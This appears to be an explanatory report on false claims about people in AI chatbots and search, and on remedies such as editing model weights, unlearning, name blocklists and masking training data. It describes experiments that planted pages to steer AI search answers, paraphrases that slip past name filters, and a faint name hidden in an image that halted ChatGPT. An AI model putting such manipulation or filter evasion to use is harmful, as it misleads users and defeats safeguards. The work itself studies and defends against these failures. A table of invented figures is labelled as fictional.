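Over 40 days in March and April 2026, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) put 55,393 trending queries to Google for *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. They split the resulting AI Overviews into 98,020 single claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. The cited pages conflicted with 4.1 per cent of the claims and did not address another 7.0 per cent, at least in the text the researchers could retrieve. The quality of the sources had little to do with how faithfully the summaries followed them. Correcting every page about a firm would therefore not guarantee a correct summary. Trending queries are mostly about well-covered subjects, so the rates may differ for a plumber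 or a parish charity.

Correcting or deleting an inaccurate page helps, but sometimes slowly. Liu and colleagues posted 27 articles on nine publishing platforms and questioned ten AI search products every day. They deleted all the articles after the measurements on day 11. Citations fell, but Doubao, a Chinese assistant, was still citing deleted articles about an invented concept when the experiment ended on day 15. Several other products also kept citing deleted articles at low rates. The researchers suggest that saved copies or slow search index updates were responsible.

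Such delays occur partly because different programs visit a page for different purposes. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) distinguishes programs that fetch a page while an assistant is answering someone from those that build search indexes and those that collect training text. A correction can reach a live answer today, a search index next month, and the training data only when a developer next collects text.

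Even after someone gets the original page deleted, an assistant may cite a copy of it on another site. *GEOHunter* (2026) traced a network that published promotional articles to influence AI answers, and found that some assistants reached the articles mainly through such copies.

### What planted pages can do

Experiments with planted pages show that a small amount of text can change an answer. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) chose 56 topics with little reliable information, known as data voids. They published one page on each topic, then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The page appeared in the answer or its listed sources in 31 per cent of the test conditions. The figure rose to 42.3 per cent when they excluded pages on the least visible websites. Only 26.8 per cent of the answers that cited or used the planted material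 included a warning about it.

A low-profile person or organisation is close to a data void, a topic on which little has been written. Liu and colleagues found that planted material was repeated more often on such a topic. Once a search product had cited their article on an invented concept, 62.9 per cent of later answers cited their material and 32.2 per cent repeated a planted detail. On a widely discussed topic, the figures were 18.8 and 3.5 per cent. The topics also differed in other ways, so the researchers do not attribute the whole gap to the amount of existing text.

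Where a page was published mattered more than how many pages there were. In all five matched comparisons, an article on a platform that AI search often cites showed up first. On the less favoured platforms, it took at least 20 articles to show up, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site got no citation within a week. This puts a small firm at a disadvantage if it posts a correction on its own new website while the false claim sits on a popular platform. Planting a claim can also be very cheap. A marketing company spent $14 to publish 13 posts about an invented research topic within 28 minutes, and one AI search product cited them within an hour.

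A firm's own website helps with some assistants but not others. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a test by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, which built a site for an invented brand, Xarumei, and questioned several assistants about it. Two versions of ChatGPT got 53 or 54 of 56 questions right and made good use of the site. Perplexity failed about 40 per cent of the questions and confused the brand with Xiaomi, the phone maker. Claude did not use the site and answered that the brand did not exist. The test covered only one brand, and Ahrefs has a commercial interest in the subject.

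None of these experiments appears to have measured separately how a planted accusation affects answers about a real private person. Such a test would raise an obvious ethical problem, though a volunteer could consent to a harmless falsehood, such as a made-up hobby. The closest real case is probably that of the Oregon man accused of posing as a footballer with the help of AI Overviews.

### An invented example

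The following case is invented, including the names and percentages. Penhallow Tuck is a three-person accountancy firm that has never been fined. A regulator once fined an unrelated investment adviser, Penhallow Wealth, £40,000. A model confuses the two when people ask about the accountants.

| Stage | Answers that mention a fine | What removed or restored the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 at launch | 30% | Accurate reports about Penhallow Wealth start the error |
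| Version 1 after a complaint | Under 1% | Fine-tuning removes it |
| Version 2 at launch | 20% | A fresh training run on the same raw data, without the fine-tuning, restores it |
| Version 2 after a second complaint | None; users get an error message | An output filter suppresses it |
| Version 3, no filter, search off | Under 1% | New articles that explain the mix-up remove it |
| Search product built on version 3 | 50% | A business directory, written with version 1 before its fix, restores it |
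| A month after the directory deletes its page | 15% | The deletion removes most of it, but a second directory has a copy |
| After the second directory corrects its copy | 4% | The model sometimes misreads a newspaper article about the original error |

The error recurred at the launch of version 2 and in the search product, but for different reasons. Fine-tuning version 3 again would not remove the directory page, and correcting the directory would not have helped with version 2, which did not search.

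The newspaper article helps version 3 distinguish the two firms, but it also gives the search product a page where "Penhallow Tuck" and "fined £40,000" appear in the same sentence. A loan broker's software still runs on the original version 1 and mentions the fine in 30 per cent of its answers. The accountants have no reason to know that this software exists.

### Testing whether the error is gone

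Suppose the firm asks about itself n times and never sees the false claim. If the true error rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent standard rules out any rate for which that chance is below 5 per cent. The highest rate still allowed is therefore the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. After 60 clean answers, the upper bound is still 5 per cent, or 50 false answers for every thousand people who ask. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent takes about 300 clean answers. At the 4 per cent rate in the last row of the table, a test of 60 answers would miss the claim about 9 per cent of the time.

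It also helps to know how often the claim appeared before the fix. If it appeared in only 2 per cent of answers, it would be absent from all 60 test answers 30 per cent of the time even if the company had done nothing.

The calculation requires independent answers, so each question should start a new conversation with the memory features off. Otherwise the model may repeat or avoid something because of an earlier exchange. When search is on, answers collected in one afternoon may also draw on the same few pages, so even a hundred of them would be weak evidence of how the model will answer next month.

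Audits of AI search show how quickly the sources change. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found that even on a comparatively steady platform, repeated runs of the same query shared only about half of the websites they cited. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) repeated its tests about two months apart. The overlap in retrieved links was 45 per cent for ordinary Google search and lower for the AI products, although the answers covered much the same topics. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) tracked which pages on a website the assistants cited. The pattern was still partly recognisable after two weeks, but after ten weeks 14 per cent of it remained for ChatGPT, 29 per cent for Gemini and none for Perplexity. These audits track sources and topics, not how long a false statement about someone lasts. But a claim about a small firm may depend on a single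 page, so a test with search on needs repeating over weeks.

Each wording needs its own test because different wordings can trigger different systems. Xu and colleagues found that an AI Overview appeared for 64.7 per cent of queries phrased as questions but only 9.5 per cent of the others. Typing "Penhallow Tuck accountants" might bring up no summary, while "Has Penhallow Tuck been fined?" brings up a false one. In the Ahrefs test, Microsoft's Copilot handled neutral questions but did badly on leading ones. Guerra and colleagues found no large effect from a sceptical or excited tone, but their planted pages did better when the question contained the pages' own keywords. The test questions should therefore include both the words of the accusation and the neutral wording a customer might use.

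A correction trained on English questions may not carry over to Polish ones, because the model was trained on different text in each language. Search may also find different pages depending on the language. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese and English products drew on largely separate sets of websites.

Testing with search on and off helps locate the source of the error. If the claim appears only with search on, the likely cause is a web page or the assistant's misreading of one. If it appears with search off, the model can produce it from its weights alone. The tester has to check that a search took place, because an assistant with search on may still decide to answer without searching. In one part of *Don't Measure Once* (2026), only 42.2 per cent of ChatGPT's answers included a citation, which the paper attributes to ChatGPT's tendency not to search when asked for definitions.

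Spreading a small test over many conditions does not solve the problem. Three wordings in two languages, with search on and off, make twelve combinations, so sixty questions would give each combination only five. Five answers without the error are compatible with an error rate of up to 45 per cent. Asking sixty questions for each combination would take 720 in total. A developer could run these automatically in minutes, but a three-person firm would have to put them to every assistant its customers might use.

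## Correcting a claim by changing the model's weights

When a false claim comes from a model's weights and not from a web page, the direct remedy is to change the weights. A company may want the changed model to state the truth instead, to lose certain information, or to answer that it doesn't know. People use "correct", "delete" and "unlearn" loosely for all three goals, but each requires a different kind of training, and training can achieve one without achieving another.

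### Replacing, removing and declining

In Brian Hood's case, replacement would make the model describe him as the man who exposed the bribery. Removal would make it behave as if it had never read about him. A model that learned to decline would answer "I don't know" to questions about his past, even though its weights might still favour the false version.

Removal has an obvious target only when the model repeats a source that is false or out of date. It makes little sense for a fabrication such as R.R.'s guilty plea, which has no stored source. The model apparently built the plea from general patterns in fraud stories, and those patterns would remain even if every page about him were deleted. Deletion could even make things worse, because a model that still partly recognised his name would have fewer facts to draw on and would guess more. Nobody seems to have tested this on real people,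 but it follows from the way models answer questions about half-familiar names. With a conflation, removing the source would delete accurate history about someone else.

Replacing a false claim requires something to put in its place. For Hood, that can be "whistleblower". For a plumber whom a model wrongly calls a convicted thief, there is no obvious replacement, because nothing happened. Most of the methods below were built for facts with a definite answer, such as a city or an employer.

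### Corrective fine-tuning

To correct one claim by fine-tuning, a developer writes questions about it, pairs them with true answers, and trains the model further on these pairs. A model can learn one answer quickly this way, but keeping the change from affecting its other answers is harder.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on one invented statement at a time. They then tested it on similar subjects for which the old answer was still right. GPT-J rated the right answer as more likely than the new one for 83 per cent of these subjects before training, but only 10 per cent afterwards. When the researchers limited how much any weight could change, the figure stayed at 79 per cent, but the model rated the new answer as more likely in only 48 per cent of reworded questions about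 the edited statement. In Hood's case, the similar subjects would be people who did plead guilty, and a poorly targeted correction could make the model describe them as whistleblowers too.

Another side effect matters for little-known people, because the model has usually never learned the truth about them. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied what happens when a model trains on unfamiliar facts. ("Hallucination" means fluent but false output.) They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times and classed the fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

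The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and they did little harm if training stopped early, but more if it continued until the model had learned everything. After that longer training, a copy given only unknown facts scored 25.8 per cent on new questions, down from 37.5 per cent at the early stop. On questions that the original model had answered reliably, its score fell from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent.

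Gekhman and colleagues think the model picks up a habit of answering without any basis. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, point to a different main cause, interference between similar names. They trained a small model on up to a million invented places, each assigned to a country. When the names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", accuracy on real places fell by as much as 39 percentage points. When the names were random codes, it fell by at most 4 points, although the model learned just as many facts. A habit of guessing should have done similar harm in both cases, so interference is the better explanation here. People's names are mostly new combinations of familiar parts, which suggests that corrections about people would also interfere with each other, though the experiment covered only places.

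Self-distillation is a fairly good remedy. The developer penalises the model during training when its output probabilities drift from those of an earlier copy. In the main experiment of Kaplan and colleagues, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, this cut the loss of other known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. A single correction is tiny next to these training sets and should do little such damage, but there is a risk when a company adds thousands of corrections.

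Training a model to decline a question doesn't require a correct fact to replace the false one. Gekhman and colleagues used a training set in which the model did not know half the facts, and replaced the answers for that half with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. Without the replacement, it answered every question and got 43 per cent right. Per hundred questions, wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22, and right answers fell from 43 to about 36. Someone facing a false accusation would gladly accept the loss of some right answers to avoid wrong ones, but a company selling a general assistant might not.

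### How ROME edits one fact

Model editing calculates the new weights directly, without further training. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in the same 2022 paper. It first finds where in the model to make the change.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, a part called attention moves information between words, and a feed-forward network then processes each word separately. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They ran each statement again with random noise added to the subject's name, which usually made the model answer incorrectly. Then they repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one internal state from the clean run, to see which states brought back the correct answer.

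Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last fragment of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that position came from the feed-forward networks in the middle layers, so ROME edits one of those. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which questions whether tracing is a good guide to editing, notes that ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, based on averaged tracing results. ROME therefore uses the same layer for every fact instead of locating each one separately.

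The next step is to treat part of that network as a memory. This part contains a matrix of weights, W, which turns one list of numbers into another. The input list acts as a key that identifies the subject, and the output list is a value that carries the information the model has stored about that subject.

Suppose a developer wanted to use ROME on the claim about Hood. The software would feed the model "Brian Hood" after 50 short random pieces of text and average the lists that enter W. This gives his key, k\*. It would then search for a value, v\*, that makes the model complete "In the banknote bribery case, Brian Hood was the" with "whistleblower". The search includes a penalty for changing how the model completes "Brian Hood is a", so that the rest of his description stays put. Up to this point, no weight has changed. The edit itself is one calculation:

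Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here Ŵ is the new matrix. The term v\* − Wk\* is the gap between what the memory should return for Hood and what it returns now. C is a matrix, estimated from Wikipedia, of the directions that the keys of ordinary text tend to use, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. Λ is the gap divided by a number chosen so that Ŵk\* equals v\*. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains that the added part is a "rank-one" matrix because it is a column multiplied by a row.

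The formula also shows how an edit can affect other people. For someone else with key k, the output moves by the same gap multiplied by (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*). In a simplified example, each key has two numbers, the first high for anyone in the bribery case and the second particular to Hood. Hood's key is (1, 1) and another man's is (1, 0). If C weighted both directions equally, the other man would receive half of Hood's change. If ordinary text uses the first direction four times as heavily, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, his share drops to a fifth. C reduces the edit's effect along directions that many subjects use, but some of the change still reaches people with similar keys.

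When ROME inserted invented facts into GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one almost every time, and for 96.4 per cent of reworded questions. For questions about similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected, the right answer remained the more probable one in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. This was much better than fine-tuning. But after an edit that made medicine the field of the physicist Pierre Curie, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues warn that a successfully edited model will still "guess plausible new facts". A model edited to correct a claim about Hood could similarly invent testimony he never gave.

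### From one fact to thousands

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to large batches with a method called MEMIT. The change to each matrix is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ has one column for each new fact, containing the subject's key. R holds the corresponding differences between the desired and current values. C₀ represents the existing memories, multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect them. ROME makes the memory return the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT minimises the total squared error over old and new facts. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in GPT-J, so that no single matrix has to change much.

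After 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J in one batch, the model gave the new answer 96.7 per cent of the time, and 89.7 per cent of the time when the question was reworded. Its accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed, from 27.0 to 26.6 per cent. When the researchers instead applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, the model gave the new answer 21 per cent of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9 per cent. Speed isn't a serious obstacle either. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J took about nine hours.

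### Why the success rates were too high

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that much of this success came from how researchers test edits. In the usual test, software gives the model the correct earlier words of the answer before it predicts each next word. If the right answer is "Horacio Coppola", the software supplies "Horacio" and checks whether the model continues with "Coppola". It also cuts the output off at the length of the right answer, so an edited model could answer that Hood was "the whistleblower, who later pleaded guilty" and get full marks.

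The researchers instead let the models write freely until they stopped, then had another language model judge the whole answer. They tested each model on real questions it had got wrong, and made one edit at a time. The figures below are for Llama-2-7b-chat, a Meta model with 7 billion weights.

| Method | Success in the usual test | Success when writing freely | The same, with the question reworded |
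|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 61% | 56% |
| ROME | 96% | 59% | 41% |
| MEMIT | 93% | 55% | 45% |
| WISE | 100% | 22% | 12% |
| GRACE | 98% | 1% | 9% |

WISE and GRACE are newer methods that store edits in added components and leave the original weights unchanged. They did worst, mainly because the models gave the right answer and then went on to make false statements. The average over six methods was 38.5 per cent. Plain fine-tuning did about as well as ROME on this model, but ROME was clearly ahead on the newer Llama-3-8b, with 69 per cent against 56 per cent for fine-tuning.

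### Implied facts and reversed questions

A false claim about a person can lead a model to give other false answers. If a model states that Hood spent 30 months in prison, it may also answer that he could not have stood for election, or that he was in a cell at a time when he was at work. A good edit would correct those answers too.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a test of this called RippleEdits, described in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Each edit comes with six types of question. One type checks logical consequences; for example, if a woman becomes someone's mother, her other children become that person's siblings. Two types combine the new fact with another one, and a fourth uses a different name for the subject. The last two check that the edit has not changed facts it should leave alone. The researchers counted only edits after which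 the model gave the new fact, and only questions that the model could answer before the edit.

Average scores for the editing methods ranged from 38 to 66 per cent. Edits usually carried over to other names for the subject, but much less often to facts that follow logically from the edit or to questions that require linking several facts. In samples of 200 failures with ROME on each of three models, roughly three quarters of the responses were non-answers or new errors, and the rest repeated the old answer. An edit made after a person complains about a false claim can therefore remove the original accusation but introduce a different mistake.

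Editing may handle a new fact's logical consequences better when the subject is obscure. On these consequences, ROME scored 53.8 per cent in GPT-J for randomly chosen subjects, most of them little known, but only 5.5 per cent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because popular subjects have more related facts to update. On Meta's LLaMA, stating the new fact in the prompt beat ROME by 29 points without changing the model's weights.

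Corrections can also fail when a question reverses the order in which a fact was taught. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. When facts were taught with the description first, as in this example, the model produced the name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time. When they were taught with the name first, it never did, and the right name was no more probable than a random one. Real facts show a similar pattern. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time.

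ROME edits also work in only one direction, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that changing both directions takes two edits. Someone researching the scandal may ask "Who went to prison over the banknote bribes?" without ever typing Hood's name. An edit attached to the key for "Brian Hood" may then have no effect until his name is already in the answer. Anyone checking a correction should therefore include questions that leave the name out.

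The reversal curse depends on how developers train the model. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. A special fine-tuning method then raised Llama's score by about 70 points. An easier fix for a single correction is to write the training examples in both directions.

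### Damage from many edits

A company that corrects claims on request would receive requests one after another. Google handled about three million requests to remove search results in the first five years of Europe's "right to be forgotten", according to Binns and Edwards. When Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits in succession, the average success rate fell to about 10 per cent.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that as edits to GPT-J accumulated, the model slowly lost earlier edits and facts about neighbouring subjects, and then collapsed. With ROME, a single edit could cause the collapse. With MEMIT, the collapse came later, but more of the individual edits failed.

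Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a geometrical explanation. A layer's internal activity varies a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. They measure an edit's relative effect in direction k as

Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ

where cₖ is how far the edit moves the activity in that direction, n is the number of sample inputs, and σₖ/√n is the typical size of the activity there before the edit. In layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest σ is about 40 million times the smallest. A shift that is negligible in the busiest direction can therefore swamp the normal signal in the quietest one, and repeated edits add up. The argument shows that these directions are fragile, but not that they carry anything important, as the researchers themselves point out. Their experiments support the practical conclusion more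 directly: editing the weights consistently damaged the models' core abilities, and a simple retrieval system did better in every condition they tried.

Newer methods withstand more edits, but still too few for an organisation that handles many complaints. One person often needs several corrections at once, as R.R. would have needed for the plea, the probation and the identity theft. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) presents RoSE, a method for making several edits about the same subject. After 40 successive edits, its overall score on Qwen2.5-7B was 64.9 per cent. RoSE beat the rival methods in most comparisons, but its score on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67.3 per cent after 20 edits to 59.2 per cent after 40.

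All of these models are small compared with the ones behind today's leading chatbots. ROME did better on larger models in RippleEdits, so editing might work better on models the size of those chatbots, but these studies do not show whether it does. Binns and Edwards wrote in late 2024 that providers were not yet offering editing or unlearning and preferred filters.

### Unlearning and promises of deletion

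Unlearning is meant to leave a model as it would have been if it had never trained on certain text. The sure way is to delete the text and retrain from the start, which is very expensive for one complaint. In a cheaper variant, SISA, the developer trains the model in segments and saves the weights along the way, so that removing a document means redoing only the affected segment. Approximate methods instead adjust the finished weights, for example by training the model further to make the unwanted text less probable.

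Approximate unlearning makes a model worse at other things, and the damage grows with the amount of text to be removed. Binns and Edwards expect little-known people to be easier to unlearn because fewer documents mention them. They think the best candidates are people with enough written about them for a model to have learned something, but not so much that removing it is impractical.

It is hard to tell whether the model has lost the information or merely stopped producing it. Researchers test this by trying to recover the information, and they often succeed. They reword the question, ask for many answers, look for traces in the model's internal activity, or briefly train the model on related text to see whether the old facts return faster than a new model could learn them.

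Checking only a model's most probable answer is not enough to show that a fact has been deleted. Gekhman and colleagues found that for 17 per cent of the facts in their question set, the model's most probable answer was never right, but the right answer sometimes appeared when the software picked less probable words. A deletion test that looked only at the most probable answer would have counted all of these facts as deleted. Kaplan and colleagues likewise caution that some of the facts their models could no longer produce may still have been in the weights, with only the models' ability to retrieve them damaged.

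An edit also doesn't delete the old claim. ROME adds one matrix to another, so anyone who has the added matrix can subtract it and restore the old claim exactly. Edits can be detectable even without that matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* uses the rank-one pattern to identify the edited layer. That could help an auditor with access to the weights confirm that a company made a promised correction.

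When a company promises to "delete your data from the model", the person affected needs to ask what it will do. It might remove a page from its stored training text or block a name, neither of which changes the current weights. It might run an approximate unlearning method, in which case the useful evidence is whether the information can still be recovered, including by rewording and repeating questions. Someone facing a fabricated claim needs a model trained to give the correct information or decline to answer.

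### After retraining

A developer who trains a new model has to calculate the edit again and cannot copy the old one. ROME calculates an edit from one model's matrix and the key that model produces for a name. A new training run starts from different random numbers, so the same name gets a different key, and adding the old edit to the new matrix would only introduce noise. A company that runs several models also has to calculate a separate edit for each.

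The record of the correction does carry over to a new model. It includes the false claim, the true answer, the evidence for that answer, and the questions that used to produce the error. A developer can use it to check whether the new model still makes the claim and, if so, edit or fine-tune the model again. The alternative is to put the correction in the training text before training begins, which for a fabrication means adding a true account.

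## Correcting a claim with filters, cleaned training data or web search

A developer has to redo any change to the weights for each new model, so companies also use tools that don't change a finished model's weights. A filter checks what users type and what the model answers. Masking hides names in the training text before the next training run. A web search gives the model current pages to answer from. OpenAI has described its use of all three to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partner regulators. The regulators' findings on these tools rest mostly on the company's statements, because OpenAI refused their request to examine its systems.

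### Name blocklists

When OpenAI puts someone's name on its blocklist, software checks prompts and answers against the list. If it finds a match in either, the user doesn't get the answer. The simplest kind of filter looks for the exact name. It costs very little to run, needs no training, and keeps working with new models as long as the company keeps using the list. Its main drawback is that it also affects people who share the name and anyone looking for true information about the person.

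Those drawbacks became visible in late November 2024, when users noticed that ChatGPT could not say "David Mayer". According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), the chatbot would start to answer "Who is David Mayer?", then delete its text and show "I'm unable to produce a response". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that using the name anywhere in a prompt ended the chat.

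Users soon found five more blocked names, listed in Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024): Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, the American news anchor David Faber and the Italian data protection lawyer Guido Scorza. Ars Technica had first run into the block on Hood's name in mid-2023.

OpenAI first said ChatGPT may leave out some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it removed that block. It did not explain the blocks on the other five names. Ars Technica concluded that those blocks probably came from complaints about false answers, but Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* objected that this was still speculation. The theory fits some names better than others. Hood and Turley had complained publicly about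 false claims. Scorza had written about how to make OpenAI delete his data, and Techdirt thinks the company responded by blocking his name. But Zittrain said he had never asked for a block, nobody could explain Faber's, and ChatGPT still discussed Mark Walters, an American radio host who had sued OpenAI for defamation.

### What a blocked name does to other people

Many people are called David Mayer. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list because a student on it had that name. A David Mayer who wanted help with his own CV would have had the same problem.

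One real David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester, had already been confused with someone on a terrorism watch list, a Chechen rebel who had once used his name as an alias. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) reports that this disrupted his travel and froze some of his payments until he died in 2023, aged 94. OpenAI would not say whether his case was connected to the block. The two cases still share a weakness, because software that checks only a name cannot tell which person it has found. Reuben Binns told The Wall Street Journal that developers need some way to distinguish people who share a name. After OpenAI lifted the block, Entrepreneur reported, ChatGPT replied that the name could refer to several people and asked for more context, which is a sensible way to handle the problem.

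A block also lets outsiders interfere. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint lettering inside an image of a maths problem. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image, and a user who had not noticed the lettering would not have known why. Ars Technica adds that a website's owner could put a blocked name on a page to keep ChatGPT from reading it.

### What it does to the person on the list

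A name filter blocks accurate information about a person as well as false claims. Turley told The New York Times that it was chilling for academics to be falsely named and then "effectively erased", and that OpenAI had never contacted him. In April 2025 MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, asked ChatGPT about him several times and got only the error message. In a December 2024 column, Turley had asked whether people should have a "positive right to be known" as well as a right to be forgotten. He notes that American law has no established precedent for such a right, and that companies have little reason to fix these omissions if nobody can hold them liable. People can easily find information about a well-known professor elsewhere, but for a self-employed plumber whose customers ask chatbots for recommendations, disappearing could do more harm than the false claim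 did.

In Hood's case, the filter may have hidden a correction. He had said that the newer version of ChatGPT described his role in the bribery scandal accurately. But by December 2024 the chatbot stopped responding when it reached his name, so users could not have read the accurate description even if the model would have written it. Once a model no longer makes the error, the filter serves no purpose and can block accurate answers. The company has to test the model with the filter off to know when that has happened.

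### How claims get past a filter

Binns and Edwards warn that name filters block both too much and too little. A user can ask "Which finance chief at Note Printing Australia went to prison?", and the model can answer that he later became a mayor near Melbourne. Neither sentence contains Hood's name, but readers could quickly identify him. An exact-match filter also misses nicknames, misspellings and names written in other alphabets. A more sophisticated filter can catch other references to the person, but each addition makes it more likely to block an answer about someone else.

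Binns and Edwards also discuss training a separate model to detect prompts likely to bring up personal information. It could warn the user, ask for a different wording or rewrite the prompt. A company could also put the list of names in the main model's system instructions and tell it not to mention them. They expect such instructions to fail sometimes and to make the model less useful when someone has a good reason to ask about a person. They consider all these measures brittle because the information stays in the model's weights.

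Some people reject filters as a remedy. ChatGPT told users that Alexander Hanff, a privacy campaigner, was dead, and he asked OpenAI to erase his data. By his account, the company put a filter on his name. He replied that this was not erasure and demanded that OpenAI delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 entirely, which it evidently did not do in response. Even a filter that works might not satisfy European law.

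The filter does not work everywhere. When Ars Technica tested the names in December 2024, they had no effect on the version of OpenAI's models that other businesses build into their products.

### Withholding one detail

OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it can now block a specific detail about a public figure while ChatGPT still gives accurate information about the rest of their life. It does this when the public has an interest in knowing about the person but the person's interest in having one detail blocked is stronger, for instance because ChatGPT gets it wrong. With this tool, ChatGPT could discuss Hood's career and his time as mayor without repeating the invented prison sentence. The regulators called targeted blocking an improvement, but they report no test of how well it works. OpenAI describes the tool as being for public figures, so a private person with the same complaint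 may still have their whole name blocked.

Claims are harder to detect with software than names. "Hood went to prison", "Hood served 30 months" and "the judge jailed him" are all versions of the same accusation, and a list of phrases will miss some of them. A filter that blocks his name near the word "prison" will catch more, but it will also block "Hood never went to prison", which is probably the correction he most wants people to read.

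A second model could check the meaning of each answer and let through those that deny the false claim. This filter would need extra computing for every answer, and it would make mistakes too. If a model makes a false claim in 30 per cent of its answers and the filter catches nine out of ten of those, the claim still reaches users in 3 per cent of answers, which a short test can easily miss.

A blocked answer can also mislead. Someone who asks whether Hood had a conviction and gets an error message may well conclude that he did. A filter could avoid this by replacing the blocked sentence with a true one, but somebody would have to write and check the replacement, and the method would then be rectification rather than suppression.

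Blocking specific details makes more sense for true facts that should stay private. OpenAI has promised the regulators that it will test making its models refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' young relatives, even when a current web page contains them. These details are true, so there is nothing to correct, and an obvious omission does the child little harm.

### Masking names before training

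Masking hides identifying details in the training text before a model is trained on it. If a local paper reported that "Joan Pascoe, of 4 Mill Lane, denied stealing from the parish fund", masking would hide the name and address and leave the rest. A model can still learn from this how such reports are written, without learning that this one was about Pascoe.

OpenAI built its own tool for masking personal information and says it used the tool throughout the training of the models now behind ChatGPT. The tool uses context to distinguish private people, public figures and fictional characters. It masks the names of private people, but for public figures it masks only private details, such as a home address but not a business address. When a text contains someone's opinions or characteristics, the tool can mask the identifiers that link them to that person.

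On a public test set, the tool found 98 to 99 per cent of the personal information and wrongly flagged 3 to 6 per cent of other text. OpenAI had first trained it on a small part of the same test set, which probably helped. The company also compared the tool's labels with human labels on 80,000 artificial chat excerpts and reported substantial agreement. Neither result shows how well the tool handles old forum posts or local news, where it may be hard to tell whether a person is a public figure.

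Even a tool with a low miss rate can leave some mentions of a person in the training data. If 50 documents mention Pascoe and the tool has a 2 per cent chance of missing each mention, the chance that at least one remains is 64 per cent. With a 1 per cent miss rate, it is 39 per cent. These figures are correct only if the misses are independent, which they probably are not, since the tool may repeatedly miss a surname that is also an ordinary word. However, the model is unlikely to learn a fact about her from one remaining mention, because models are poor at recalling facts that appear only once.

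### Whether masking prevents false claims

OpenAI argues that masking reduces the risk of models training on inaccurate information about individuals, and the regulators accept that it may. The argument holds for false and outdated sources. If a blog wrongly accuses Pascoe of theft and the tool hides her name, the model cannot learn the accusation against her from that blog. Masking can also prevent some mix-ups between people, because a model cannot attach one private person's conviction to another if the convicted person's name was hidden in its training data.

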